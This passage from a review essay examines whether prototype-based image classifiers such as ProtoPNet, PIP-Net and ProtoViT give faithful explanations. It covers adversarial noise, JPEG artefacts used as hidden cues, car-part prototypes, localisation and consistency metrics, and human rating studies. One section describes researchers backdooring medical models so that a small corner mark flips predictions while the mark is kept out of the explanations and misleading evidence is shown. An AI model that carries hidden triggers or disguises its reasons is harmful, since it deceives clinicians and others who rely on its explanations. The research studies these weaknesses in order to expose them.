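Hoffmann and colleagues also measured how often the search succeeds, using 200 correctly classified photographs for each of two networks. For each photograph, they tried to move the matches of the five highest-scoring prototypes, and counted a success if any of the five scored higher at a new location than at its old one. They then repeated the test on networks given adversarial training, in which the training photographs contain deliberately harmful noise.

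| Backbone and training | Accuracy on clean photographs | Photographs with a match that noise could move |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training cut the success rate by more than half, but it cost about 20 percentage points of accuracy, which few users would accept.

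The rates of 99.5% and 93.0% are for a search that has full access to the network and needs only one success in five attempts. They don't measure how often a camera would produce harmful noise by accident. The search picks a damaging pattern out of all the equally faint ones, and random sensor noise is very unlikely to resemble it. The experiment does show that the vector at a bird's stomach can depend heavily on pixel differences that no person can see.

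### Compression as a hidden cue

The other half of the condition is that patches that look alike to a person should also score alike. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail and leaves slight artefacts. They picked 100 of the 200 CUB species at random and compressed all the photographs of those species to 20% quality. Then they trained ProtoPNet on the compressed and uncompressed photographs together, again with three backbones.

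They took a compressed test photograph that the network classified correctly and noted the highest-scoring prototype and its score. They then gave the network the original, uncompressed version. The two versions look almost identical to a person, but in the examples they show, the prototype's score dropped sharply. The other scores didn't shrink in proportion, so different prototypes scored highest and the explanation changed too.

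The accuracy figures show how much the networks relied on compression. When the test photographs were compressed like the training photographs, accuracy was 80.2%, 82.1% and 81.1% for the three backbones. On the original test photographs it was 44.8%, 46.1% and 49.6%. The two tests differ only in the photographs of the 100 compressed species, which make up about half of the set. Accuracy on those species must therefore have fallen by about twice the overall drop, or 63 to 72 percentage points.

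Compression had become a real clue to the species, because a network that detects it can rule out half of the possible answers. The clue seems to have helped, since all three networks scored higher on the matching test set than ordinary ProtoPNets with the same backbones did on ordinary photographs. Yet the explanation showed only a patch of one bird beside a patch of another, with a score. A person would naturally conclude that the plumage had matched, which might be partly right, but nothing in the explanation would lead them to suspect that compression had affected the score.

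This seems to me the more important of the two experiments, because such a cue can arise without anyone attacking the network. A hospital might collect most of its images of one disease from one scanner. Hoffmann and colleagues mention that lighting, zoom, movement and the recording device could also produce artefacts. But their experiment is an extreme case, since they heavily compressed every photograph of the affected species and no others. A weaker association would presumably have a weaker effect.

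As a remedy, they also tried compressing each training photograph with a probability of one half, whatever its species, so that compression carried no information about the class. The scores became much less erratic, though some of the problem remained. Accuracy on the original photographs was 76.3%, 77.7% and 76.3%, which is a loss of about two points for ResNet-34 and practically none for the other two networks compared with ordinary training. The remedy is easy to apply, but the person training the network has to know about the artefact beforehand.

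Hoffmann and colleagues write that ProtoPNet usually produces explanations people can understand, and they present their paper as a call for caution rather than a case against prototypes. They worry more about medical images than about birds, because people easily spot an absurd match between birds, while a doctor may hope to learn something new from the network and can't tell whether the reported pattern is the one the network used.

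### Finding the property behind a match

A match with a prototype doesn't show why the model scored the two images as similar. To find out, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, alter one visual property of a bird photograph at a time and record how much the similarity score falls. They chose five properties that matter in human vision: hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture. They reduce saturation by blending the photograph with a grey version of itself, and contrast by blending it with a uniform grey. They distort shape by shifting narrow strips of the picture sideways, and weaken texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps the bird's outline.

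The importance of a property for one match is a simple subtraction:

importance = score of the original photograph − score of the altered photograph

Suppose a photograph scores 4.6 against a prototype. It scores 4.4 when its hue is changed, 2.9 when it is smoothed and 4.7 when its contrast is reduced. Subtracting each of these invented scores from 4.6 gives hue an importance of 0.2, texture 1.7 and contrast −0.1. The match depends mainly on texture, and lowering the contrast made the photograph slightly more similar to the prototype. Averaging such differences over the training photographs gives each property a global importance for the prototype, which a person can look up before the network classifies anything new.

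The method identifies the respect in which two patches are similar, as Goodman asked, and the results are sometimes surprising. One prototype shows a bird's red, webbed feet. A person might take it to stand for webbed feet in general, but the method gave hue high importance and shape low importance. Nauta and colleagues looked at photographs of other species that scored highly against this prototype and found red feet without webbing. Another prototype shows a red eye, but its hue had little importance, and it also matched birds with black eyes. The matches shared a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye.

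Several prototypes of the white pelican look almost the same to a person. According to the importance scores, one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and another on texture. Across all 2,000 prototypes, the importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely, while saturation and contrast rarely mattered much.

The checks on high-scoring photographs are the best evidence for the method because they test the prediction that red feet without webbing should match if hue matters and webbing doesn't. But there are only a few of these checks, and the researchers chose them. Their statistical check is harder to accept. They calculated the global scores from the training photographs and again from the test photographs, and they report tiny p-values as confirmation that the two sets of scores do not differ significantly. In the test they used, a tiny p-value would normally indicate that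 the sets do differ. Even perfect agreement would show only that the scores are stable.

The results also depend on how strong each alteration is. A large change of hue and a barely visible change of shape would make hue look important whatever the network had learned. Nauta and colleagues therefore tuned the five alterations until each moved the training photographs equally far in latent space on average. This is sensible if the aim is to describe the network, but a person might still find one alteration much more noticeable than another. The alterations also overlap, since smoothing away texture can soften an outline, and Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the properties as if they were independent.

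In ProtoPNet's formula, the same increase in squared distance lowers the similarity score more when the original distance is small. If ε is 0.0001, an alteration that raises the squared distance from 0.01 to 0.06 lowers the score from 4.6 to 2.9, for an importance of 1.7. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 lowers the score by only 0.06. Importance scores can therefore rank the properties behind one match, but a higher score for a property in one photograph than in another doesn't necessarily mean that altering it moved the vector further.

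Finally, the method can only cover properties that somebody thought to alter. JPEG artefacts aren't among the five. Smoothing might remove some of them, but the explanation would then list texture, and a reader would probably think of feathers. Anyone who suspects a particular artefact can add it as a sixth alteration, since the calculation stays the same.

### Birds explained by cars

The experiments so far alter only the photograph. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) alters the network's prototypes instead. It uses ProtoViT, a newer model in which each prototype consists of up to four small patches. Each patch adds at most 1 to the similarity score, so a perfect match scores 4. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024), which introduced ProtoViT, gives encouraging examples, such as a red-belly prototype that moved to the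 bird's red back when the belly was masked.

Baniecki and Biecek trained ProtoViT on CUB and then replaced its bird prototypes with patches from photographs of cars. After further training, the best of three versions still classified 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% when its prototypes came from birds. The smallest version's accuracy fell more, from 84.5% to 77.8%. The explanations became absurd. In one case, the strongest evidence that a bird was a Least Auklet was that its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4.

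One can explain such a match by noting that eyes and headlights are both round and shiny. Baniecki and Biecek offer several explanations of this kind, such as black wings matching black car doors, but warn that they are biased guesses about what the network learned. People who see two patches side by side look for a resemblance and usually find one. They do the same when both patches show birds, but then the guess is more plausible and harder to doubt.

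Car parts can identify birds because the prediction needs only a set of reference points in latent space and suitable weights for the similarity to each. A navigator can similarly work out a ship's position from its distances to a few lighthouses, although the ship doesn't resemble a lighthouse. The car patches can serve as reference points if they lie close enough to the old prototypes.

Baniecki and Biecek's experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that prototypes are meaningful, because the network can do nearly as well with prototypes that plainly aren't. It doesn't show that ordinary prototypes are meaningless. Nobody would install car prototypes by accident, because projection in ProtoPNet searches only photographs of the right species. Anyone who saw a whole car in the explanation would also object at once, although Baniecki and Biecek point out that a car is harder to recognise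 from a small patch.

In their other experiment, they deliberately sabotaged PIP-Net, which has no projection step. They first trained versions of it to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. They then trained these models further to change their answer whenever a small mark appeared in a corner of the image, while keeping the mark out of the explanation. The mark changed 75% to 91% of the predictions, depending on the dataset and backbone, and 78% to 97% when they also trained the model to display misleading evidence for its new answer. Accuracy on unmarked images fell by zero to six percentage points.

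Looking through all the prototypes in advance doesn't reveal this kind of tampering, because the images used to illustrate them contain no marks. Individual explanations sometimes reveal it, since the model occasionally highlighted the mark. Such an attack requires control over training, so most users have little reason to expect it. But the result matters even without an attack, because medical images already contain accidental features that occur alongside a diagnosis without causing it, and a model can learn to use those too.

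PIP-Net is designed to give scores near zero to images unlike anything in its training data, which should offer some protection. Baniecki and Biecek couldn't reproduce this behaviour. Their medical models treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and assigned a class to every bird photograph.

As an alternative, they suggest concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have named and labelled, such as wing colour, and then predict the class from those concepts. They argue that people would notice if a named concept were swapped for a car part, and that a wrong concept is easier to spot than a slightly odd patch. This is plausible, but they note that no one had yet studied hidden triggers in such models. Labelling concepts also takes work that prototypes were meant to avoid.

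Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype-based networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", which goes further than their results. The experiments show that the architecture alone guarantees little, but they don't establish how interpretable a particular, honestly trained network is.

### Limiting how far a small change can move the vectors

Adversarial training defends against the kinds of noise used in training. Another defence limits how much the backbone can stretch the distance between two inputs. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if it never stretches this distance by a factor of more than L. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove that with such a limit, robustness in latent space implies robustness to changes in the image. If the predicted class stays the same as long as the latent vector moves by less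 than ε, and the backbone stretches distances near the image by a factor of at most L, then no alteration of the image smaller than ε/L can change the class. For example, if ε is 1 and L is 4, no alteration smaller than 0.25 can change the class.

The limit is difficult to enforce exactly. Khan and colleagues add random noise to the training images and penalise the backbone when it amplifies the resulting changes too much. This takes less computation than adversarial training, but it checks only the samples drawn, so the robustness they report is based on tests and isn't mathematically guaranteed. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, their model was still about 53% accurate under a strong attack that reduced the accuracy of the models without the constraint to almost zero. Its prototypes stand for whole images, and the experiments measured accuracy, so we don't yet know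 whether the method would keep a part-prototype, such as a bird's head, in place.

A Lipschitz limit would also address only part of the similarity gap. It stops a backbone from giving nearly identical images very different vectors, as happened with the JPEG photographs, but it doesn't stop the backbone from giving very different images similar vectors. Khan and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a backbone that gives every image the same vector is perfectly stable and useless. Even in less extreme cases, a stable network can still give a sun and a dog similar vectors.

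Some evidence links robustness to human-like features. Khan and colleagues cite earlier work in which robustly trained networks learned features closer to those people perceive. In another study they cite, one network was trained to be less sensitive to small changes, and people found its mistakes more plausible than those of other defended networks. These findings are reasons to test the idea in part-prototype models, but neither concerns the matches those models make.

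### From altered images to ordinary ones

Deliberate noise and car prototypes are far from normal use. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) reviews several studies that tried milder changes. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped or rotated test photographs and found that ProtoPNet then matched them to different prototypes, some from other species. ProtoTree's prototypes stayed the same, and so did its path to the answer. Rymarczyk and colleagues changed the brightness, contrast, colour and perspective of photographs. This only slightly reduced the accuracy of ProtoPNet and of ProtoPShare, which is based on ProtoPNet but shares prototypes between classes.

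The two findings for ProtoPNet are compatible because they measure different things. The sum over prototypes can favour the same species even when different prototypes contribute to it. *OPAL* (2026), which presents a more recent prototype-based classifier, shows that removing two of the model's components left its accuracy intact but made its prototypes markedly less likely to stay on the same part of the bird when random noise was added. A developer who reports only that accuracy holds up in poor lighting has therefore not shown that the explanations do too.

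Researchers can test text classifiers in a similar way, by changing the wording of a passage. In two examples from *Robust Text Classification* (2023), a prototype-based network kept its correct answer after the change, and its two most influential prototypes stayed the same. But the meaning of those prototypes came mostly from the class labels of the nearest training passages. A reader can therefore learn from a stable match that the passage still resembles others of its class, but can learn little about why.

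These experiments are useful to someone deciding whether to trust a model on ordinary photographs, mostly because they isolate causes. If a photograph's score drops when only its compression has changed, compression must be responsible. Two unaltered photographs of different birds differ in pose, light, background and plumage, so a low score between them could have many causes. A single clear failure also refutes the claim that the architecture guarantees agreement with people.

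The same control makes it hard to estimate how often explanations mislead in practice. The experimenter chooses the type and strength of the alterations, so the failure rate depends on those choices as much as on the network. An altered photograph is also nearly a copy of the original, whereas a prototype-based explanation pairs parts of two different birds. It is usually harder to judge whether those parts look alike than whether a compressed photograph looks like its original, and none of these experiments tested whether people think they do. An estimate for ordinary use would need a representative sample of the matches a model actually makes, with people's judgements of each.

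## Automatic tests of what prototypes point to

People see a ProtoPNet explanation mostly as a photograph with an activation map over it and a box around the part that matched the prototype. Comparing the two boxed beaks is useful only if the box marks what the network compared. Researchers can check this by computer for every photograph in a test set. They have also devised scores for how reliably a prototype stays on one part of a bird. These tests are inexpensive and repeatable because they don't require people to judge what looks similar.

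### How the software places the box

The software draws a prototype's activation map over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by stretching a 7 by 7 grid of scores to fit. Each cell then covers 32 by 32 pixels, or about 2% of the photograph. Interpolation fills in smooth values between the cells, so the map looks as detailed as the photograph although it is based on only 49 scores.

The box is the smallest rectangle around the pixels with the highest values. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, describe these as the top 5% of pixels, while Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, use the top 10%. If the pixels form a compact square, it is about 50 pixels wide at 5% and 71 at 10%.

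A convolutional network mixes neighbouring positions at every layer, so a cell at the top left of the grid also depends on pixels outside the top left of the photograph. Stretching the map treats that cell as if it described only the top left. One layer with a 3 by 3 filter computes each value from a region three pixels wide. Two such layers widen the region to five pixels, and three widen it to seven. The network also halves the grid's width five times, from 224 to 7, and each halving doubles the number of pixels between neighbouring cells. On the final grid, each additional 3 by 3 layer therefore widens the region by 64 pixels, and four widen it by 256, more than the width of the photograph.

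A cell's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. Carmichael and colleagues report that in most of the backbones used for these models, the average receptive field is the whole photograph, and that the smallest, in VGG19, is about 70% of it. A cell's score can therefore depend on 35,000 to 50,000 pixels, while the box typically shows a few thousand.

The map can even point to the wrong corner. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Keep the Faith* with a two-layer network that takes a 3 by 3 pixel image. Each layer's filter copies the value from one step up and to the left, which moves everything in the image down and to the right. If only the top-left pixel is lit, only the bottom-right cell of the 2 by 2 output lights up. The stretched map then marks the bottom-right corner, where the image is blank. The proof shows that the architecture doesn't guarantee that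 a network keeps the image's layout. Nobody would train this particular network, though, and the albatross heads in Chen and colleagues' examples suggest that real ones keep at least some of the layout.

The scoring sheet can therefore be more faithful than the picture, because it lists the similarity scores that ProtoPNet added up, while the box in the picture is a guess about which pixels produced those scores.

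Even a well-placed rectangle can be hard to interpret. Elhadri and colleagues show prototypes from a network trained on pictures of neighbourhoods with lower and higher house prices. The patches are so large that they contain several things, and a person can't tell which of them influenced the network.

### How much the pixels outside the box matter

A large receptive field shows which pixels could affect a score, but not how much they do. To measure this, Sacha and colleagues took each test photograph in CUB, found its highest-scoring prototype and drew the box. They then searched for changes outside the box that would lower the prototype's score, which would be impossible if the score depended only on the pixels inside it. They made these changes in 40 small steps, each in the direction that reduced the score most.

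They measured how far the box moved by its location change, which is 1 minus the ratio of the area that the old and new boxes share to the area that they cover together. If a box of 72 by 72 pixels moves 8 pixels to the right, the two boxes share 64 × 72 pixels and together cover 80 × 72, so the location change is 1 − 0.8, or 20%.

They tested four models with a ResNet-34 backbone, then retrained each with a repair, described below. The table gives averages over three training runs.

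| Model | Location change | Fall in similarity score | Accuracy before and after | Location change with repair | Fall in score with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4%, 68.2% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8%, 76.0% | 30.0% | 8.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5%, 70.4% | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6%, 75.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |

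For a box of 72 by 72 pixels, a location change of 24% corresponds to a sideways shift of about 10 pixels. ProtoPNet's boxes therefore stayed roughly in place on average, though a few may have moved much further. The fall in its scores is more serious than it looks, because the score is a logarithm. For example, the head of the red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499. A fall of 23.7% would leave about 4.96, which corresponds to a fivefold increase in squared distance, from 0.0014 to 0.007. After the changes, an average of 13.5 more prototypes of other species outscored the one that had originally scored highest.

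Like the noise experiments in the previous section, this test searches for the worst case, so the figures don't measure how much the background usually contributes to a score. They do show that a person who looks only inside the box can miss something that affects the result.

The receptive field explains at least part of the problem. When Sacha and colleagues gave ProtoPNet a VGG16 backbone, which has a narrower receptive field than ResNet-34, the score fell by only 7.0%. The similarity measure also seems to matter. TesNet compares vectors by projecting one onto the other instead of using ProtoPNet's distance. TesNet stayed just as robust after the researchers removed its special training terms, so they suspect that the projection is responsible for its robustness.

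Their repair has two parts. During training, the network processes each photograph twice, once whole and once with everything outside the highly activated region blacked out, and an extra loss term penalises any difference between the two activation maps. The researchers also hide random rectangles in half of the training photographs. Hiding rectangles alone reduced the fall in ProtoPNet's score from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. It adds almost nothing to the training time, while the extra loss term adds about 40%. The repair did little for ProtoPool, whose boxes moved the most even though its focal similarity rewards compact matches.

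The repair makes the box a better guide to which pixels affect the score. However, the network can still match those pixels to the prototype for a reason people wouldn't guess, because the extra loss term compares a photograph only with a masked copy of itself, not with the prototype's photograph.

### Dividing the score among the pixels

Wolf and colleagues keep the backbone's layout but replace the map. Their method, ProtoPFaith, divides a prototype's score among the pixels using Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average amount that the player adds to the result across all the orders in which the players could join.

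Suppose a prototype scores 0 on a blank image, 2 when only the bird is visible, 1 when only the background is visible and 5 when both are. The bird adds 2 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. The background adds 1 or 3, so its value is 2. The two values add up to the full score of 5. In ProtoPNet's stretched map, the values don't add up to the score, and pixels that had no effect can be brightly coloured.

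An exact calculation would have to consider every combination of visible pixels, which is impossible with 50,000 pixels, so ProtoPFaith approximates it. It also drops the logarithm from ProtoPNet's formula. This makes the prediction a weighted sum of distances, so each pixel's contribution to the prediction can be calculated from its contributions to those distances.

On bird photographs, the ordinary maps usually marked a small spot as the source of a prototype, while most of the Shapley maps covered the head and body, along with large parts of the background. On chest X-rays that showed either pneumonia or healthy lungs, the ordinary maps placed almost all prototypes in the background. The Shapley maps included parts of the lungs, but also general anatomy such as the heart and spine.

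To compare the maps, Wolf and colleagues started with the training image that each prototype came from, whose distance to the prototype is zero by construction. They removed the pixels that a map ranked as most important and recorded how much the distance grew. The ordinary maps scored 0.0004 for birds, 0.0018 for dogs and 0.0014 for X-rays, while the Shapley maps scored 3.7, 1.9 and 8.8 (higher is better). These differences are large, but the test favours Shapley values because they too are calculated from the effect of removing pixels. Both the test and the method also rely on images with missing pixels, which the network did not see in training.

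If the Shapley maps are right, "part-prototype" is a misleading name for what these networks learn. The vector that supposedly represents a beak would summarise most of the photograph, and a person comparing two cropped beaks would be comparing the wrong things. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prototypes take up most of the image and that cropping cannot represent them faithfully. They admit that their maps are harder to interpret and leave open how an explanation could be both faithful and easy to understand.

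### Networks that see less of the photograph

Carmichael and colleagues object to claims about which pixels mattered within a receptive field because they think nobody can verify them. They prefer to make the receptive field small. Their model, PixPNet, uses a standard backbone only up to an earlier layer, before the receptive fields cover the whole photograph. An algorithm then computes exactly which pixels each cell can draw on. In the new map, each pixel gets the highest score of any cell whose receptive field contains it.

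The test of the maps started with an image of random pixels and restored the real ones, beginning with those the map ranked highest. A good map should quickly bring back the prototype's original similarity score.

| Backbone of PixPNet | Average receptive field | Accuracy on CUB | Pixels restored, new map | Pixels restored, stretched map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, cut at fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
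| VGG16, cut at fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG19, cut at fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |
| ResNet50, cut at third stage | 69.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 97.8% |

The new map needed fewer pixels in every case. With the VGG13 backbone, it needed 13% of the pixels, while the stretched map needed 84%. The stretched map had therefore ranked many of the important pixels low.

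A small receptive field lowers accuracy somewhat. The VGG13 version, in which a cell's receptive field is about 70 by 70 pixels, is 4.8 percentage points less accurate than the VGG19 version and 6.4 points less accurate than the most accurate PixPNet, which reaches 81.8%. Carmichael and colleagues call PixPNet the only model of its kind that truly localises to parts of an image. This is fair for the VGG13 version, but the most accurate version has an average receptive field of 100% of the image, so by their own standard it is no better than the models they criticise.

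Comparisons with older models' accuracy are also uncertain. The researchers used photographs not cropped to the bird, which makes the task harder. They also found that ProtoPNet's published code uses accuracy on the test photographs to guide training, and that none of the later models they examined uses separate photographs for this. Published accuracies may therefore be slightly too high.

### Does a prototype stay on one part?

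Once the box has a position, a computer can check which part of the bird it contains. CUB gives the locations of 15 parts, including the back, breast, eyes and legs, in every photograph. Researchers didn't train the models on these locations, so they can use them as a test.

The simplest score is purity, defined in the original PIP-Net paper as the fraction of a prototype's patches that overlap the same labelled part. If eight of ten patches overlap the beak, the purity is 0.8.

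In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) proposed two scores, consistency and stability. They wanted these to replace human studies, which they consider laborious and subjective, and hand-picked examples. Both scores use the test photographs of the prototype's own species and a 72-by-72-pixel box centred on the highest point of the stretched map.

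To calculate consistency, they list the parts inside the box for each photograph. They call a prototype consistent if the same part appears in the box in at least 80% of the photographs. The network's consistency score is the percentage of its prototypes that are consistent. For stability, they add random noise to each photograph and check whether the box still contains the same parts. The stability score is the percentage of photographs where it does, averaged over all prototypes.

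Here is an invented prototype whose species has five test photographs:

| Photograph | Parts in the box | Parts in the box after noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | beak, eye | beak, eye |
| 2 | beak, eye | beak |
| 3 | beak | beak |
| 4 | beak, eye | beak, eye |
| 5 | wing | belly |

The beak appears in four of the five boxes, or 80%, which is just enough for the prototype to count as consistent. The prototype's list of parts is unchanged in three of the five photographs (1, 3 and 4), so its stability is 60%. If the network had three other prototypes, whose most frequent parts appeared in 100%, 60% and 40% of their boxes, two of the four prototypes would be consistent, and the network's consistency score would be 50%.

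The example also shows some quirks in the scoring. The box in photograph 2 may have moved only enough pixels to no longer cover the eye, but this counts as much against stability as the jump from wing to belly in photograph 5. If that second box had stayed on the wing, it would have counted as stable, even though the wing is the wrong part for a beak prototype. A prototype that lands on the same part 79% of the time also counts no more towards consistency than one that lands at random.

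With a ResNet-34 backbone, the main models scored as follows on CUB:

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6% across five backbones, so at least two thirds of its prototypes failed the test with each backbone. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the prototypes are not interpretable. The low scores are strong evidence against the claim that each prototype stands for a part such as a head or wing, because the test compares photographs of a single species, where the parts should be easiest to match.

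They also report that more accurate models tend to have higher scores. Within ProtoPNet, species with a larger share of consistent prototypes were classified more accurately, and consistency rose during training. But a model can be accurate without being consistent: five ProtoTrees with a different backbone, pretrained on images of plants and animals, together reached 87.2% accuracy but only 16.8% consistency. The definition of consistency may suit ProtoTree badly, because it assigns each prototype to one species, while ProtoTree uses its prototypes to sort many species.

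Huang and colleagues' own model adds two things to a revised ProtoPNet. The first trains the deep layers to keep the spatial pattern of the early layers, where each cell depends on only a small area of the image. The second lets a prototype contribute only to its own species. Without this restriction, a wing prototype of the Chipping Sparrow has to match that bird's wing but not the almost identical wing of the Field Sparrow. Removing this conflict raised consistency from 52.9% to 67.5%, and preserving the spatial pattern added another three points. However, Carmichael and colleagues point out that the model with the highest consistency in the table skips projection, so its prototypes need not be real patches.

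Other researchers have adopted the two scores as targets. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024), for example, reports consistency 3.8 to 9.4 percentage points above earlier models on four backbones. Such gains are useful, but they depend partly on how the software draws the map. For PixPNet with the VGG16 backbone in the earlier table, the same network and prototypes had a consistency of 44.1% with the stretched map and 69.5% with the map based on receptive fields. With ResNet50, the receptive-field map lowered consistency from 53.5% to 47.9%, although it did better in the test that restored pixels.

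The box also covers about a tenth of the photograph, so around a bird's head it can contain the beak, eye and throat together. A prototype can then match the beak in one photograph and the throat in the next, and still count as consistent because the eye is in both boxes. Carmichael and colleagues, who use the score themselves, list the fixed box as a notable weakness because it doesn't account for which parts of the photograph the network can use.

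Consistency also doesn't measure whether the parts look alike. A prototype from a male red-winged blackbird's wing could match the wing in every photograph of the species and get a perfect consistency score, even though its explanation for each female would show a red shoulder beside a brown one. Similarly, a prototype can always match the beak, even when people think the beaks look nothing alike.

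Conversely, a prototype for yellow feathers might match the breast in one photograph and the belly in another. It would fail the consistency test, but someone who saw two patches of the same yellow might readily accept the match. Purity has both limitations too, because it also depends only on the names of parts.

### Birds with known parts

CUB marks each part with a single point, so researchers have to guess how far a wing extends. *FunnyBirds* (2023) avoids this by using computer-generated birds whose parts are labelled precisely. It trained ProtoPNet on these birds and examined 1,000 patches that the network matched to prototypes. Only 51% touched the same part as the prototype's own patch and 26.3% touched no part of a bird, leaving about 23% that touched a different part.

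This comes closer to measuring human similarity than consistency does, because it compares the two patches that a person would see side by side. The 51% is still best read as an upper limit on agreement with human judgements. The creators say only that those matches could agree with human notions of similarity, since two patches that touch the same part may differ in colour and shape. The rate could also be different for real birds, because a rendered bird may give a network different clues than a photograph does and, as we have seen, much depends on where the software puts the patch.

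*Tell me why* (2025) uses the same birds to calculate consistency and stability from exact part labels. It also proposes that score sheets include the fraction of the prediction that the displayed prototypes account for. For the woodpecker sheet in the first section, this would be about 52%.

### Perceptual distances in place of people

A perceptual distance is meant to measure directly how different two images look, so a lower value should mean that they look more alike. Two common ones are LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares the features that the two images produce in a trained network, and DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity), which compares their structure and texture.

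Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, use both distances to evaluate a new prototype-based classifier. They write that human judgements would be ideal but were not feasible, and they call the distances imperfect stand-ins.

Kim and Ha's network stores 2,000 whole images, drawn at random from the training set, as its prototypes. It encodes a new image as a vector and then updates an internal state 24 times. Each update mixes in the new image's vector and a blend of the stored images, with the most weight on those that best fit the current state. The network uses the final state to predict the class and reconstruct the image. It shows the three stored images with the most weight as the explanation. Kim and Ha reason that images that help reconstruct the input should also resemble it.

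On average, their model's LPIPS and DISTS values were 17% better than those of ProtoPFormer, an earlier prototype-based model, but the gain varied widely between datasets. For the top prototype, LPIPS fell from 0.306 to 0.170 on handwritten digits, but only from 0.677 to 0.644 on CUB, the bird dataset that this field mostly studies. ProtoPNet scored 0.679 on CUB, so all the models performed similarly there.

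Another weakness of the CUB comparison is that two of the models performed badly. In Kim and Ha's experiments, ProtoPNet classified only 22.4% of the birds correctly, far below its accuracy in the original paper, and ProtoPFormer classified 50.5%, compared with the 84.9% that Carmichael and colleagues list. Models this inaccurate represent their designs poorly. Comparing whole images would also put a part-prototype model at a disadvantage, because its explanation is only that one part matches.

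LPIPS and DISTS come from research on image quality, where the usual task is to judge how different a damaged copy looks from the original. Comparing two birds of one species in different poses is much harder, since a person can see that their heads match even if almost nothing else in the photographs does. Both distances also rely on neural networks, which only partly match people's choices, as the second section showed.

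Kim and Ha's other, more inventive test uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which are sorted into 20 groups of five. Pines and oaks, for instance, are both in the group of trees. Kim and Ha trained each model on the group labels only, then checked whether the top prototype for a picture came from the same class as the picture. The top prototype for a pine should be another pine, even though pines and oaks had the same label in training.

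Kim and Ha's model succeeded for 39.9% of the pictures, ProtoPFormer for 19.5%, ProtoViT for 15.9% and ProtoPNet for 2.3%. Kim and Ha give the chance level as 1%, but a model that always found the right group and then picked one of its five classes at random would score 20%. ProtoPFormer's result is therefore what we would expect from a model that had learned only the groups. ProtoPNet's is so low that most of its prototypes probably came from the wrong group. Only Kim and Ha's model scored well above 20%, so it is the only one that clearly found distinctions its labels didn't contain.

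That is good evidence of a finer measure of similarity, and it addresses the worry that training on labels discards such distinctions. But the hidden classes are also labels, so the test can count a match as an error even when the images look alike. For example, an oak in winter can look more like a bare tree of another species than like an oak in full leaf.

Automatic scores can also conflict with one another. Kim and Ha calculated a third measure, how much information the prototypes share with the input image. When they removed two loss terms that keep the model from relying on too few or too many prototypes, this measure rose from 0.121 to 0.149, its best value in that series of experiments. But the two perceptual distances, LPIPS and DISTS, both got worse, with LPIPS rising from 0.540 to 0.582. Only human ratings could show which version's prototypes people would find more similar to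 the input image.

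## Studies that ask people whether the matched parts look alike

Researchers can show people a prototype and the part it matched side by side and ask whether the two look alike. Their answers are the most direct evidence on the similarity gap. The percentages need careful reading because they depend on the wording of the question, how the parts are marked, which matches are shown and who judges them.

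### Ratings on a four-point scale

In *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared several kinds of visual explanation in a series of human studies. They recruited 50 people for each study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The main tasks, covered in the next section, tested whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. People who saw explanations from ProtoPNet or ProtoTree also rated how similar each prototype was to the region it had matched, from 1 ("not similar") to 4 ("similar").

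The photographs came from CUB's test set. Kim and colleagues' *Supplementary material for “HIVE”* reports that each study used ten sets of images, with five people for each set. For ProtoPNet, the researchers removed the activation maps, similarity scores and weights from the explanations. They also shuffled the prototypes, which the model normally lists from most to least similar, so people had no hint of how the model had scored a match.

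For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The scores accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in the ratings. Disagreement among raters weakens a correlation, but the ratings would have to be almost pure noise to reduce a correlation of 0.5 to 0.06.

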